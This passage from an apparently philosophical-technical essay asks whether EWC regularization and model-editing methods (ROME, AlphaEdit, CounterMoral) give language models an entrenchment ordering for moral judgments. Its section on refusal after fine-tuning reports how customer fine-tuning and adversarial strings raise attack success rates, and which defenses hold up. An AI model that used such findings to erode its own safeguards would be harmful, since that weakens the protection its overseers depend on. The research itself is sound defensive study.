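In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson studied empirically, under fully controlled conditions, whether language models come close to the coherence that the derivation assumes. They trained small language models from scratch on texts in an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, which work like "is less than" and "is greater than". The language has a few logical rules, such as that if x is less than y and y is less than z, then x is less than z. The models learned by filling in missing words, which they did by giving each candidate word a probability. Betz and Richardson devised ways to elicit degrees of belief from such models and to measure how far those degrees depart from the rules of logic, the laws of probability and Bayesian updating, the standard account of how degrees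 of belief should respond to evidence.

After pretraining on consistent texts, the models' degrees of belief were still globally inconsistent. Betz and Richardson then had the models generate texts that expressed their provisional beliefs and train on those texts. This self-training gradually made the degrees of belief more coherent, both logically and probabilistically. When the models received new evidence, continued self-training spread its effects to related beliefs, in rough agreement with Bayesian updating. Betz and Richardson conclude that suitably trained language models can display advanced rational skills. They mean this as a claim about what is possible, which one good example can support, not about language models in general.

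In the experiments, unlike in Aravanis's mapping, the logical relations hold between the contents of sentences and a model can violate them, so its coherence is not guaranteed. The artificial language has no conjunctions, so conjunctiveness cannot be tested in it directly. But closure also implies that if several judgments together entail another, the entailed judgment must be at least as hard to dislodge as the least entrenched of the others, and this can be tested without conjunctions. Some moral judgments have the same structure as the sentences in this language. If a model accepts that torture is worse than theft and that theft is worse than lateness, "torture is worse than lateness" should be at least as hard to dislodge as the less entrenched of the first two.

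Betz and Richardson elicited degrees of belief and did not measure costs of rejection, but their results count against the closure assumption as it stands. The assumption covers every setting that training can reach, and ordinary pretraining reached inconsistent settings even in this tiny language. By switching self-training off while the models took in new evidence, they found that it was essential to keeping the beliefs coherent. Developers who fine-tune a model only on new examples, with no step that restores consistency, therefore have little reason to expect its costs of rejection to obey dominance.

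## The view that important weights carry entrenchment

Ordinary fine-tuning moves every parameter in whatever direction lowers the loss on the new data. Developers can add a term to the loss that makes some parameters harder to move than others. If earlier learning depends most on those parameters, their resistance resembles entrenchment, because what the network learned earlier becomes harder to change, and some of it harder than the rest. The resistance belongs to weights rather than sentences, but we can use it to calculate how strongly a given judgment resists change. Researchers devised these methods to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new, and did not present them as models of belief revision.

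### A spring on every parameter

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the best-known of these methods, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), and derived it from Bayes' rule. Suppose a network has learned task A from data D_A and now trains on task B with independent data D_B. The most probable parameters θ, given both sets of data, are those that maximise

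log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B)

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on task B, and the last does not depend on θ. Everything that task A contributes is therefore in the middle term, and a developer who knew that term could throw the old data away. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it near θ*, the parameters at the end of training on A. Since θ* is a peak, the slope there is zero, and the first part of the expansion that varies with θ is quadratic:

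log p(θ | D_A) ≈ constant − ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ F (θ − θ*)

This step, the Laplace approximation, replaces the true distribution with a bell curve centred on θ*. F is the Fisher information matrix, which near a minimum of the loss is equivalent to the loss's curvature. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, or 10¹⁸ entries for a billion parameters. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number F_i per parameter, which *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as an approximation to the full version. With the signs reversed, so that training minimises the result, the loss becomes

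L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Developers choose the factor λ, which is not part of the derivation, to set how much the old task matters compared with the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each parameter to its old value, with F_i as the spring's stiffness.

Their main test used images of handwritten digits. Each new task shuffled the pixels of every image in a different fixed way, so the network had to relearn how to read the digits. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Springs of equal stiffness on all parameters preserved the first task much better but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. EWC preserved the first task and still let the network learn the second. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed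 the result on shuffled and rotated digits, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports that weighting the penalty by the Fisher information, or by a substitute that takes less computation, works significantly better than weighting all parameters equally. The benefit thus comes from differences in stiffness between parameters, which matters for the analogy because uniform resistance to change would contain no ordering.

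### Different estimates of importance

The stiffness F_i measures how strongly the network's output probabilities respond to a small change in parameter i:

F_i = the average of (∂ log p_θ(y|x) / ∂θ_i)², taken at θ = θ*

The average runs over inputs x from the old data and, for each input, over answers y drawn from the network's own output distribution. Developers compute it in several ways, five of which van de Ven (2025) compared in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*. The exact method considers every possible answer to every old input. The second does the same for a random sample of 500 inputs. The third draws one answer per input at random, and the fourth uses only the correct answer. The fifth, which popular software libraries use, adds up the gradients of a whole batch of examples before squaring them.

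On an easy digit task, the best accuracy was about 99% with every method, compared with 85.41% without EWC. On a harder task with photographs, accuracy was 69.53% without EWC, 84.91% with the exact method, 84.57% with the sample of 500 inputs, and between 83.28% and 83.77% with the other three methods. The best λ differed between methods by orders of magnitude. Van de Ven notes that papers rarely describe how the Fisher information was computed and concludes that many published EWC scores could probably be better.

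The batch method can also assign low importance to a weight that two answers depend on. If raising the weight makes one answer more probable and the other less probable, their gradients can cancel before they are squared.

Two related methods use the same kind of penalty with different importance scores. Synaptic Intelligence adds up how much each parameter's movements lower the loss during training on the old task, then divides the total by the square of the distance the parameter moved (Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas, 2025, *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*). Memory Aware Synapses measures how sensitive the network's output is to small changes in each parameter. *From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) cites Benzing's result that both scores approximate the square root of the Fisher information. A parameter with four times the Fisher information of another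 then incurs only about twice the penalty for the same change. This keeps the parameters in the same order but may change the order of the judgments that depend on them, as a calculation below shows.

### Why stiffness resembles entrenchment

The resemblance rests on three features of EWC. First, resistance to change comes in degrees, since F_i can take any value from zero upwards. Second, it comes from past learning, because the old data and the parameters learned from them determine F_i. Third, enough contrary evidence can overcome it. When parameter i has moved a distance Δ from its old value, the penalty pulls it back with a force of λF_iΔ, so new data move it further only if they pull harder than that. As long as λF_i is finite, a strong enough pull can move the parameter, just as any moral judgment in the AGM model can be given up. EWC therefore can't give a developer a judgment that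 no data can dislodge.

EWC also has a policy for repeated change, which the original theory of entrenchment leaves open. After task B, the developer computes the Fisher information for B and adds a second penalty to the first, or merges the two into one. This makes what the network has just learned harder to change, so it need not be the first thing lost in the next round, whereas an agent that changes its old ordering as little as possible gives up its newest beliefs first.

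Stiffness is less like entrenchment in its origin. Gärdenfors linked entrenchment to a belief's value for planning and reasoning. F_i measures only how sensitive the network's answers on some reference data are to one parameter. A weight that the network's grammar depends on may be stiffer than one that its verdict about torture depends on, because grammar affects every sentence in the data.

### What it costs to flip a judgment

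To compare EWC with an ordering of judgments, we need to convert stiffness into a cost for each judgment. The calculation below is an illustration and does not come from the literature on EWC. Take a prompt to which the network can answer "wrong" or "not wrong". Let the margin m be the log-probability of "wrong" minus that of "not wrong", and let g be the gradient of this margin, which lists how fast it changes with each parameter. For a small change Δ in the parameters, the new margin is roughly m + gᵀΔ. The verdict flips when gᵀΔ reaches −m. With λ = 1, the cheapest change that achieves this minimises ½ΔᵀFΔ, and standard calculus gives

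Δ = −m F⁻¹g / (gᵀF⁻¹g), at a cost of m² / (2 gᵀF⁻¹g)

This is the change needed to reject a judgment, as described in the previous section, but for a single prompt and measured by the EWC penalty. Flipping a judgment incurs a large penalty if its margin is large and it depends on stiff parameters.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies how fine-tuning degrades a model's safety skills, such as refusing harmful requests. It shows that if the model starts out optimal at a skill, a small weight change Δ reduces that skill by about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the full Fisher matrix computed on examples of the skill. The measure can therefore be read as roughly the least damage to the reference behaviour that flipping a judgment requires.

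This measure also avoids a defect of plain distance. Rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit changes how far they must move to flip a judgment, but the Fisher information changes to compensate exactly, so the measure stays the same. A penalty weighted by the square root of the Fisher information does not stay the same under such rescaling.

Consider a network with two parameters and F = diag(4, 1), so the first is four times as stiff as the second. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *AlignGuard-LoRA*, with stiffnesses of 9 and 1, to explain how such a penalty steers learning into the less sensitive direction. Suppose the network's judgment that burning a cat for fun is wrong has margin m = 2, and the gradient for that wording is g = (1, 0). Then gᵀF⁻¹g = 1/4, and the smallest penalty that flips the judgment is 4 / (2 × 1/4) = 8. A rewording, "setting fire to a cat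 for fun", has the same margin, but its gradient is (0.6, 0.8), which has the same length but points mostly along the less stiff parameter. Then gᵀF⁻¹g = 0.36/4 + 0.64 = 0.73, and the smallest penalty that flips the judgment is 4/1.46, or about 2.74.

The two wordings express one judgment, so an entrenchment ordering must rank them equally. But the EWC penalties for flipping them differ by a factor of almost three, and the rewording can flip while the original holds. The lowest-penalty change that flips the rewording is about (−0.41, −2.19), which leaves the original wording with a margin of about 1.59. The network then condemns burning a cat but accepts setting fire to one. A moral judgment has to hold across wordings, so it is lost as soon as one wording fails. The penalty for losing it is therefore the lowest penalty among its wordings, here at most 2.74.

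The formula also fails to track logical relations. Suppose instead that the gradient (1, 0) belongs to the rule against cruelty and (0.6, 0.8) to the verdict on burning cats. The formula then assigns 8 to the rule and only 2.74 to the verdict that the rule entails, which violates dominance. This can happen because the formula contains only margins, gradients and stiffnesses, which need not be consistent with entailment.

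The requirement that an ordering rank contents is easier to meet. F by itself ranks only parameters, but the margin and gradient show how much each judgment depends on each parameter. We can compute both for any prompt.

The formula also predicts which judgment gives way in a conflict. Suppose the rule against cruelty has m = 2 and g = (1, 0), so dropping it carries a penalty of 8, and the promise rule has m = 3 and g = (0, 1), so dropping it carries a penalty of 9/2 = 4.5. If new data rule out accepting both and favour neither, the way to fit the data with the smallest penalty is to drop the promise rule. Because penalties are numbers, such rankings are also transitive. But if we replace F by its square root, diag(2, 1), as Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses roughly do, the penalty for the cruelty rule falls to 4 while the penalty for the promise rule stays at 4.5, so the cruelty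 rule is dropped instead. Which of two moral judgments yields can thus depend on a technical choice that its makers never intended as a moral one. Gradient descent also may not find the change with the smallest penalty, so even calculating the penalties correctly would not guarantee the outcome.

### Parameters that the reference data never exercised

Suppose the second entry of F is 0 because no answer in the reference data depended on the second parameter. Changing that parameter by −2.5 then lowers the margin of "setting fire to a cat" by 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, which flips the verdict with zero penalty, while "burning a cat" keeps its full margin. An accepted verdict that can be flipped with zero penalty also violates minimality.

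An entrenchment ordering has to cover new cases, but EWC protects verdicts on new cases only so far as those verdicts depend on the same parameters as the reference data. EWC may preserve the verdict on hedgehogs because it shares parameters with the verdict on cats, but the fact that the rule against cruelty entails the hedgehog verdict gives it no protection.

Directions with almost no penalty seem to be common. Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix of language models on 100 safe answers and found that a few directions carried most of the sensitivity. They also stress that the matrix changes as training moves the parameters, so protection computed once, at the old optimum, can become outdated. This concern applies to standard EWC, which keeps F fixed while the network trains on the new task. They prove that under certain conditions ordinary fine-tuning bends towards the sensitive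 directions even if it starts almost perpendicular to them, and that the damage then grows early on at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. The theorem covers only fine-tuning without a penalty.

A parameter with a low Fisher value can still matter, even to the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to play the video game Breakout and then added noise to its weights. The network tolerated noise better when they concentrated it on parameters with low Fisher values than when they spread it evenly, so the Fisher information does track importance. But noise confined to directions with no Fisher information did as much harm as the noise concentrated on low values, when it should have had no effect. They concluded that the method was "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant".

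Another distortion affects judgments that the reference data do contain. In a network with one parameter and a single reference judgment, to which it gives probability p, the Fisher information is p(1 − p) times the square of the margin's slope. The penalty for flipping the judgment is therefore ½p(1 − p)m², where m = log(p/(1 − p)). This is about 0.22 at p = 0.9 but only 0.02 at p = 0.999, so the penalty is about nine times smaller for the more confident judgment. The reason is that when a network is nearly certain, small changes hardly affect its output probabilities, and the quadratic approximation wrongly extends this to large changes. Moving from 0.999 to 0.5 actually alters the output distribution more than moving from 0.9 to 0.5 does, by about 0.69 against 0.37 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. More thorough past learning can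 thus produce less protection, contrary to the analogy.

### Refusal after fine-tuning

Most of the evidence about values in trained language models concerns the refusal of harmful requests. Refusal is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set that a model complies with, so a lower rate is safer. Refusal is not a moral judgment, because a model could decline to explain how to burn a cat and still answer that burning cats is fine, or condemn the act and then supply instructions. The experiments show how well a trained behaviour survives an update, so they bear on moral judgments only by analogy.

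Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, ran the most direct comparison of EWC with its alternatives. They model a service that customises a model using data its customers upload. The provider first uses 10,000 prompts to train a base model to be safe. Half are harmful requests paired with refusals, and half are harmless requests that look dangerous, which discourage the model from refusing everything. The provider then fine-tunes the model on the customer's data, which are either 5,000 school maths problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, or 10,000 programming tasks.

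They did all fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They averaged attack success over three sets of harmful requests, and another language model judged whether each answer was safe. The main comparison used the model LLaMA2-7B and customer data without harmful content.

Besides EWC, they tested five methods. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores no old data but penalises changes in the model's last internal activations on the customer's examples, a form of distillation. Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores some safety prompts with the raw scores the safe model gave to possible next words, and trains the new model to reproduce those scores. Refresh Learning replays stored prompts and refusals and adds a deliberate unlearning step. A-GEM uses stored safety examples to correct any update that would raise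 the loss on them. MagMax merges models after training by keeping the larger of the two stages' changes to each weight.

| Method | Attack success after maths | Maths score | Attack success after reviews | Review accuracy | Attack success after code | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
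| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |

After maths training with EWC, the model complied with 44.8% of harmful requests, compared with 66.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.5% with DER. This protection was weak, but EWC did little harm to maths performance. After programming training, EWC cut attack success from 46.4% to 8.7%, but the model's coding score fell from 20.7% to 8.5%. If EWC had restricted changes only to the weights that refusal depends on, the model should have been able to learn to program by changing the others.

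The methods that keep safety examples did much better. DER stored only 250 prompts for the maths and review tasks and 500 for programming, yet the model kept refusing requests from three test sets. With harmful material in the maths data, cutting the store from 250 prompts to 50 raised attack success only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Replay protects answers directly, so it comes closer than EWC to protecting contents. But DER weights every stored prompt equally, so it does not determine which of two stored answers the model should give up if they conflict.

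Alssum and colleagues then mixed harmful requests, with compliant answers, into the customer's data. They left EWC out of this test because its results on clean data were too uneven. With 10% harmful data in the maths set, attack success was 76.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 16.6% with A-GEM, 2.7% with LwF and 2.3% with DER. When the harmful share rose to 20% and then 30%, attack success rose to 55.6% and 59.9% with LwF, but only to 3.5% and 4.8% with DER.

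Even an entrenched belief should yield to enough contrary evidence, but LwF's resistance failed suddenly between 10% and 20%, and it depended on the customer's examples. LwF compares old and new activations only on those examples. When more of them are harmful requests with compliant answers, the two parts of its loss conflict more often. Alssum and colleagues cite earlier work showing that distillation becomes difficult when the new data differ greatly from the original model's training data.

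DER made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. After fine-tuning on the maths data with 10% harmful content, the DER model refused 14.4% of these requests, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. DER also kept attack success low on two other models after maths training, at 7.1% on Mistral-7B and 4.0% on Gemma-2B, compared with 83.7% and 78.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues tested EWC only on LLaMA2-7B and do not describe how they computed its Fisher information. Van de Ven's comparison suggests that the method of computing it could affect EWC's score.

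### How far the EWC result generalises

Using LoRA may also have put EWC at a disadvantage. LoRA adds the product of two small matrices, A and B, to each frozen weight matrix. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, prove that penalising changes to A and B separately generally differs from penalising the change in the full weights, because each entry of the product depends on both matrices. On an image-recognition benchmark with ten successive tasks, accuracy was 82.99% with no penalty, 86.41% with separate penalties and 87.91% with a penalty on the product. Across their benchmarks, penalising the product beat plain LoRA by 8.92% on average.

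Other safety tests of EWC have given mixed results. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned three models on general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension in sequence. On a standard set of harmful requests, average attack success on Qwen2.5-7B was 17.4% with EWC and 36.7% without it. The gains were much smaller on Qwen3-4B (14.1% against 16.6%) and LLaMA-3.1-8B (40.2% against 44.2%). The paper reports that EWC worsened safety on LLaMA-3.1, but attack success was slightly lower with EWC on this test. On a second, more varied set of attacks, attack success on that model was higher with EWC (31.0% against 27.8%), though scores varied enough between runs that the difference may be noise. Leaving out training examples with unusually large gradients worked better than EWC on all three models.

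*SafeAnchor* (2026) reports a harder test, in which an algorithm searched for strings of text that would overcome the model's refusals. After three rounds of specialised training, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat refused 31.2% of such attacks with plain LoRA, 36.4% with EWC and 78.4% with the paper's own method. *AlignGuard-LoRA* gives more support for using the Fisher information. Das and colleagues use it to find directions in which small changes damage refusal, and penalise movement along them. They report up to 50% less loss of safe behaviour than with standard fine-tuning, but their method also includes other penalties, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the Fisher weighting.

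The strongest result in favour of this view concerns knowledge. Šliogeris and colleagues trained all 2 billion parameters of Gemma2 on Lithuanian web text, using Fisher information computed from a benchmark of academic questions in English. EWC reduced forgetting on all seven English benchmarks and improved results on five of the seven Lithuanian ones. Without EWC, the model lost much of its ability to solve school maths problems, which the web text did not exercise. With λ above about a million, it kept that ability, even though the problems were not from the benchmark used to compute the Fisher information. Protection can therefore extend beyond the reference data when those data are broad. With λ above about 10¹¹, however, the model hardly changed.

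Ning and colleagues investigated why it is difficult to find a λ that protects old abilities and still permits new ones. They trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 on eight varied tasks in sequence. The average final score was 0.524 with EWC, 0.509 with Synaptic Intelligence and 0.495 with Memory Aware Synapses, compared with 0.379 without protection. On ten biomedical tasks, EWC gave no overall benefit, scoring 0.477 against 0.482 without protection. When they raised λ from 100 to 10,000 on the varied tasks, the share of each task's score that the model retained rose from 0.896 to 0.991, but the average score immediately after learning a task fell from 0.584 to 0.412.

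Their explanation is that each weight serves many unrelated concepts. They broke the model's activations down into features, directions that each respond mainly to one concept, and found that a typical neuron's output involved between 500 and 1,350 of them. They then measured how far protecting the neurons ranked most important for one task by Fisher information would constrain the features used by another. The other task's features were constrained at 91% to 96% of the rate for the protected task's own features. If moral judgments share weights in the same way, protecting the weights behind a judgment about cruelty would make a judgment about promises almost as hard to change, along with much that has nothing to do with morality.

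## The view that locality in model editing carries entrenchment

EWC protects the weights that some reference data depend on, and those weights serve many judgments at once. Model editing instead starts from a single fact or judgment. A developer writes down the answer the model should give and computes a small update to the weights that produces it. The update should leave the model's other answers unchanged, a requirement called locality. Because locality explicitly specifies what must survive a change, it is a natural candidate for the role of entrenchment in belief revision. Researchers developed editing mainly to correct outdated or false facts without retraining, not to model belief revision.

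### Three measures of an edit

Most editing methods represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Tim Cook, is the CEO of, Apple). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, describe the three standard measures of an edit:

- Reliability: the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit.
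- Generalization: it also gives the new answer to paraphrases of that prompt.
- Locality: its answers to unrelated prompts stay the same.

Some papers call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity".

Each measure has a rough counterpart in the AGM model. Reliability resembles the postulate of success, which requires the agent to accept the new sentence, so that φ belongs to K * φ. Generalization resembles the postulate that logically equivalent sentences produce the same revision, though paraphrases are a much narrower class than logical equivalents. Locality resembles minimal change. If φ is consistent with K, an AGM revision removes nothing from K.

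Locality stops resembling minimal change when the new sentence has logical consequences for other beliefs. Suppose a developer edits a network so that it judges burning a cat for fun to be acceptable. An agent with a closed belief set would have to give up the rule against cruelty to stay consistent. A locality test that includes the rule would count this as damage. An edit with perfect locality would leave the network affirming the rule while denying that burning a cat for fun is wrong.

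*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists a fourth measure, portability, which is whether the edited knowledge carries over to factual reasoning. Someone still has to decide which other answers should change with the edit and which should stay the same. This is one source of the conceptual objections Peter Hase and colleagues have raised to model editing.

### How ROME inserts a fact

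In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They ran the model on 1,000 factual statements in three ways. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the model's representation of the subject, such as "the Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal activation to its value from the normal run.

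The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token (piece of text) of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of that recovery came from the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

Meng and colleagues therefore treat one weight matrix W in a middle-layer MLP as a memory. It receives a key k, a list of activations that represents the subject, and returns a value Wk, which represents what the model recalls about that subject. To insert a fact, ROME finds a key k\* for the subject and a value v\* that makes the new object probable. It then looks for the new matrix Ŵ that maps k\* to v\* and disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible. The solution is

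Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C records how heavily ordinary keys use each direction, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the update by any other key k shows how far that key's value moves. If r = v\* − Wk\* is the change at the edited key, the change at k is

r × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The update has the same form as the lowest-penalty change under EWC, with C in place of the Fisher information F. The more heavily Wikipedia text uses a direction, the harder it is for ROME to move it. As with EWC, this graded resistance applies to directions, not to judgments.

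To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and questions about similar subjects. On GPT-2 XL, ROME made the inserted object more probable than the true one in 100% of cases and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, the true object remained more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning a single layer also succeeded in 100% of cases, but the figure for similar subjects fell to 40.4%.

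An older benchmark, zsRE, did not reveal this damage. It measures locality with questions about unrelated facts, and accuracy on them was 24.2% before editing, 24.2% after ROME and 23.2% after fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues explain that damage is most likely to reach neighbouring subjects, which zsRE's questions rarely touch. A locality score therefore covers only the things that the tester chose to check for unwanted changes.

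### AlphaEdit's projection

ROME trades old facts off against one another, whereas *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) strictly requires edits to preserve chosen facts. The developer collects the keys of these facts as the columns of a matrix K₀. The directions orthogonal to all of these keys, if any exist, form the null space, and an update confined to it cannot affect the preserved facts.

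The calculation begins by splitting K₀K₀ᵀ into its eigenvectors, which are directions, and its eigenvalues, which measure how heavily the preserved keys use each direction. AlphaEdit keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are zero, as the columns of a matrix Û, and forms the projection P = ÛÛᵀ. For any update Δ,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The preserved keys keep their old values however large Δ is. AlphaEdit then chooses the Δ that minimises

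‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and K_p holds the keys of facts from earlier edits. The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the update small, and the third discourages changes to the earlier edits.

Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat any value up to 0.01 as zero. The preserved values can therefore move slightly. The preserved set is 100,000 triples drawn at random from Wikipedia, so it contains encyclopedic facts and was not chosen to include moral judgments.

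Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3. AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on reliability and 94.2% on generalization, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT, an extension of ROME that inserts many facts at once. Locality fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's fall does not contradict the proof, which covers the sampled keys, whereas CounterFact measures locality on prompts about neighbours of the edited subjects.

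### A case with two coordinates

An invented example shows how an unlisted judgment can change. Suppose that keys have two coordinates and the memory returns a single number, which is positive when the network judges an act wrong. The weights are W = (1, 2). The developer preserves the judgment that breaking a promise is wrong, which has key (1, 0) and output 1. The projection is then P = diag(0, 1), so updates can change only the second weight.

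The developer now edits the judgment that it is wrong not to tip a waiter. Its key is (0, 1), and the edit moves its output from 2 to −2. If we ignore the term that keeps the update small, the update is (0, −4). The promise judgment's output stays at exactly 1.

The judgment that burning a cat for fun is wrong has the key (0.8, 0.6) and is not on the preserved list. Its output starts at 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2. It receives a shift of −2.4, which is 0.6 of the shift given to key (0, 1), so its output falls to −0.4. The network now classifies burning a cat for fun as acceptable, although this judgment started with twice the output of the promise judgment, which was on the list.

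Protecting one judgment can also increase an edit's effect on others. Suppose the developer instead edits the cat judgment, changing its output by an amount r. The table shows the changes in the other two judgments as multiples of r.

| Update | Promise judgment, key (1, 0) | Tipping judgment, key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change in the weights | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| ROME with C = diag(4, 1) | 0.38 | 1.15 |
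| AlphaEdit preserving (1, 0) | 0 | 1.67 |

AlphaEdit can use only the second coordinate, where the edited key is 0.6, so it has to change that weight by r/0.6. Fully protecting the promise judgment nearly triples the effect on the tipping judgment, compared with the smallest weight change that achieves the same edit.

While the promise judgment is on the preserved list, no permitted update can change it, even if the developer tries to edit it. AlphaEdit therefore makes listed judgments immune to change, as shielded contraction does, and this protection is stronger than entrenchment.

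### Minimal change without a ranking

The case for the analogy is still stronger than it was for EWC in one respect, because edits and locality tests both target particular content. A developer who wants to keep a model's judgments about cruelty can write them down and check them after each edit. With AlphaEdit, the developer could also add the keys of those judgments to K₀.

Locality lacks a ranking. In the test case from belief revision, an agent learns that the cruelty rule and the promise rule cannot both be right, and entrenchment determines which one the agent gives up. An editing method cannot work from that conflict alone, because its input must specify which answer to change and what to change it to. The developer therefore has to choose which rule to give up before the edit begins.

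Locality then protects everything outside the target equally. If a network loses one of a hundred listed answers, it scores 99%, whether the lost answer was that torture is wrong or that bad tipping is. Locality therefore provides a principle of minimal change, but not the ordering that Alchourrón and colleagues needed to choose between different minimal changes. A developer could give torture more weight in the score, but that ranking would come from the developer, not the network.

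AlphaEdit does have a minimal ordering. It protects the preserved sample by a strict condition and earlier edits only by a penalty, so a new edit can alter an earlier edit but not a preserved fact. But this ordering has just two levels, and a fact's level depends on whether it came from the sample or from an edit. A trivial fact about a town in the Wikipedia sample is therefore protected more strictly than any moral judgment that a developer has inserted.

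Editing one statement also does not reliably change logically related ones. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in only one direction. The model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits.

### Editing moral judgments in CounterMoral

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) applied model editing directly to moral judgments. Ripa and Davies ran their experiments mostly on GPT-2 XL and completed them in 2024. Their dataset has more than 1,200 edits, divided among deontology, care ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism. Each edit has an action, a verb and a judgment, and replaces a common judgment with an unusual one. In one edit, cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". In another, confessing to a mistake demonstrates "self-incrimination"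 instead of "accountability". GPT-4 wrote the actions, judgments and test prompts.

Ripa and Davies tested generalization by rewording either the action, so that "cheating" might become "bending the rules during an exam", or the relation, so that "demonstrates" might become "showcases". They compared ROME with SERAC, IKE, LoRA, and fine-tuning of one layer. SERAC sends a second model any prompts that seem relevant to an edit, and IKE puts examples of the edit into the prompt. Neither changes the original weights. The table gives average scores across the four ethical frameworks, with 300 edits in each.

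| Method | Original wording | Action reworded | Relation reworded | Change on neighbouring prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.0005 |
| LoRA | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.0009 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.0004 |
| SERAC | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.0 |
| IKE | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.0027 |

ROME scores low on reworded actions because it takes its key from the last token of the action phrase, and a different phrase produces a different key. On a smaller set of 30 general actions per framework, the score for reworded actions rose with model size, from 0.30 on GPT-2 XL to 0.47 on Llama-2-7b. Inserting 300 edits at once with MEMIT gave much the same pattern as inserting them one at a time with ROME. MEMIT scored 0.93 on the original wording, 0.26 on reworded actions and 0.80 on reworded relations.

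Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA's advantage may mean that moral reasoning is spread more widely across the parameters than factual knowledge is, but the results don't establish this. CounterFact's paraphrases keep the subject's name, so ROME's 96.4% on facts should be compared with its 0.79 on reworded relations. The remaining gap could have many causes.

A network holds a moral judgment only if it gives that judgment across different wordings, so ROME usually fails to give it the new one. The edit may still remove the old judgment, since the network no longer holds it if it fails to give it under even one wording. In AGM terms, the edit would be a successful contraction and a failed revision. This assumes that GPT-2 XL held the old judgment before the edit, which is doubtful for much of the dataset. Ripa and Davies subtracted the probability of the new judgment from that of the original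 one in the unedited model. The difference was clearly positive for utilitarianism, small for deontology, and close to zero for care ethics and virtue ethics.

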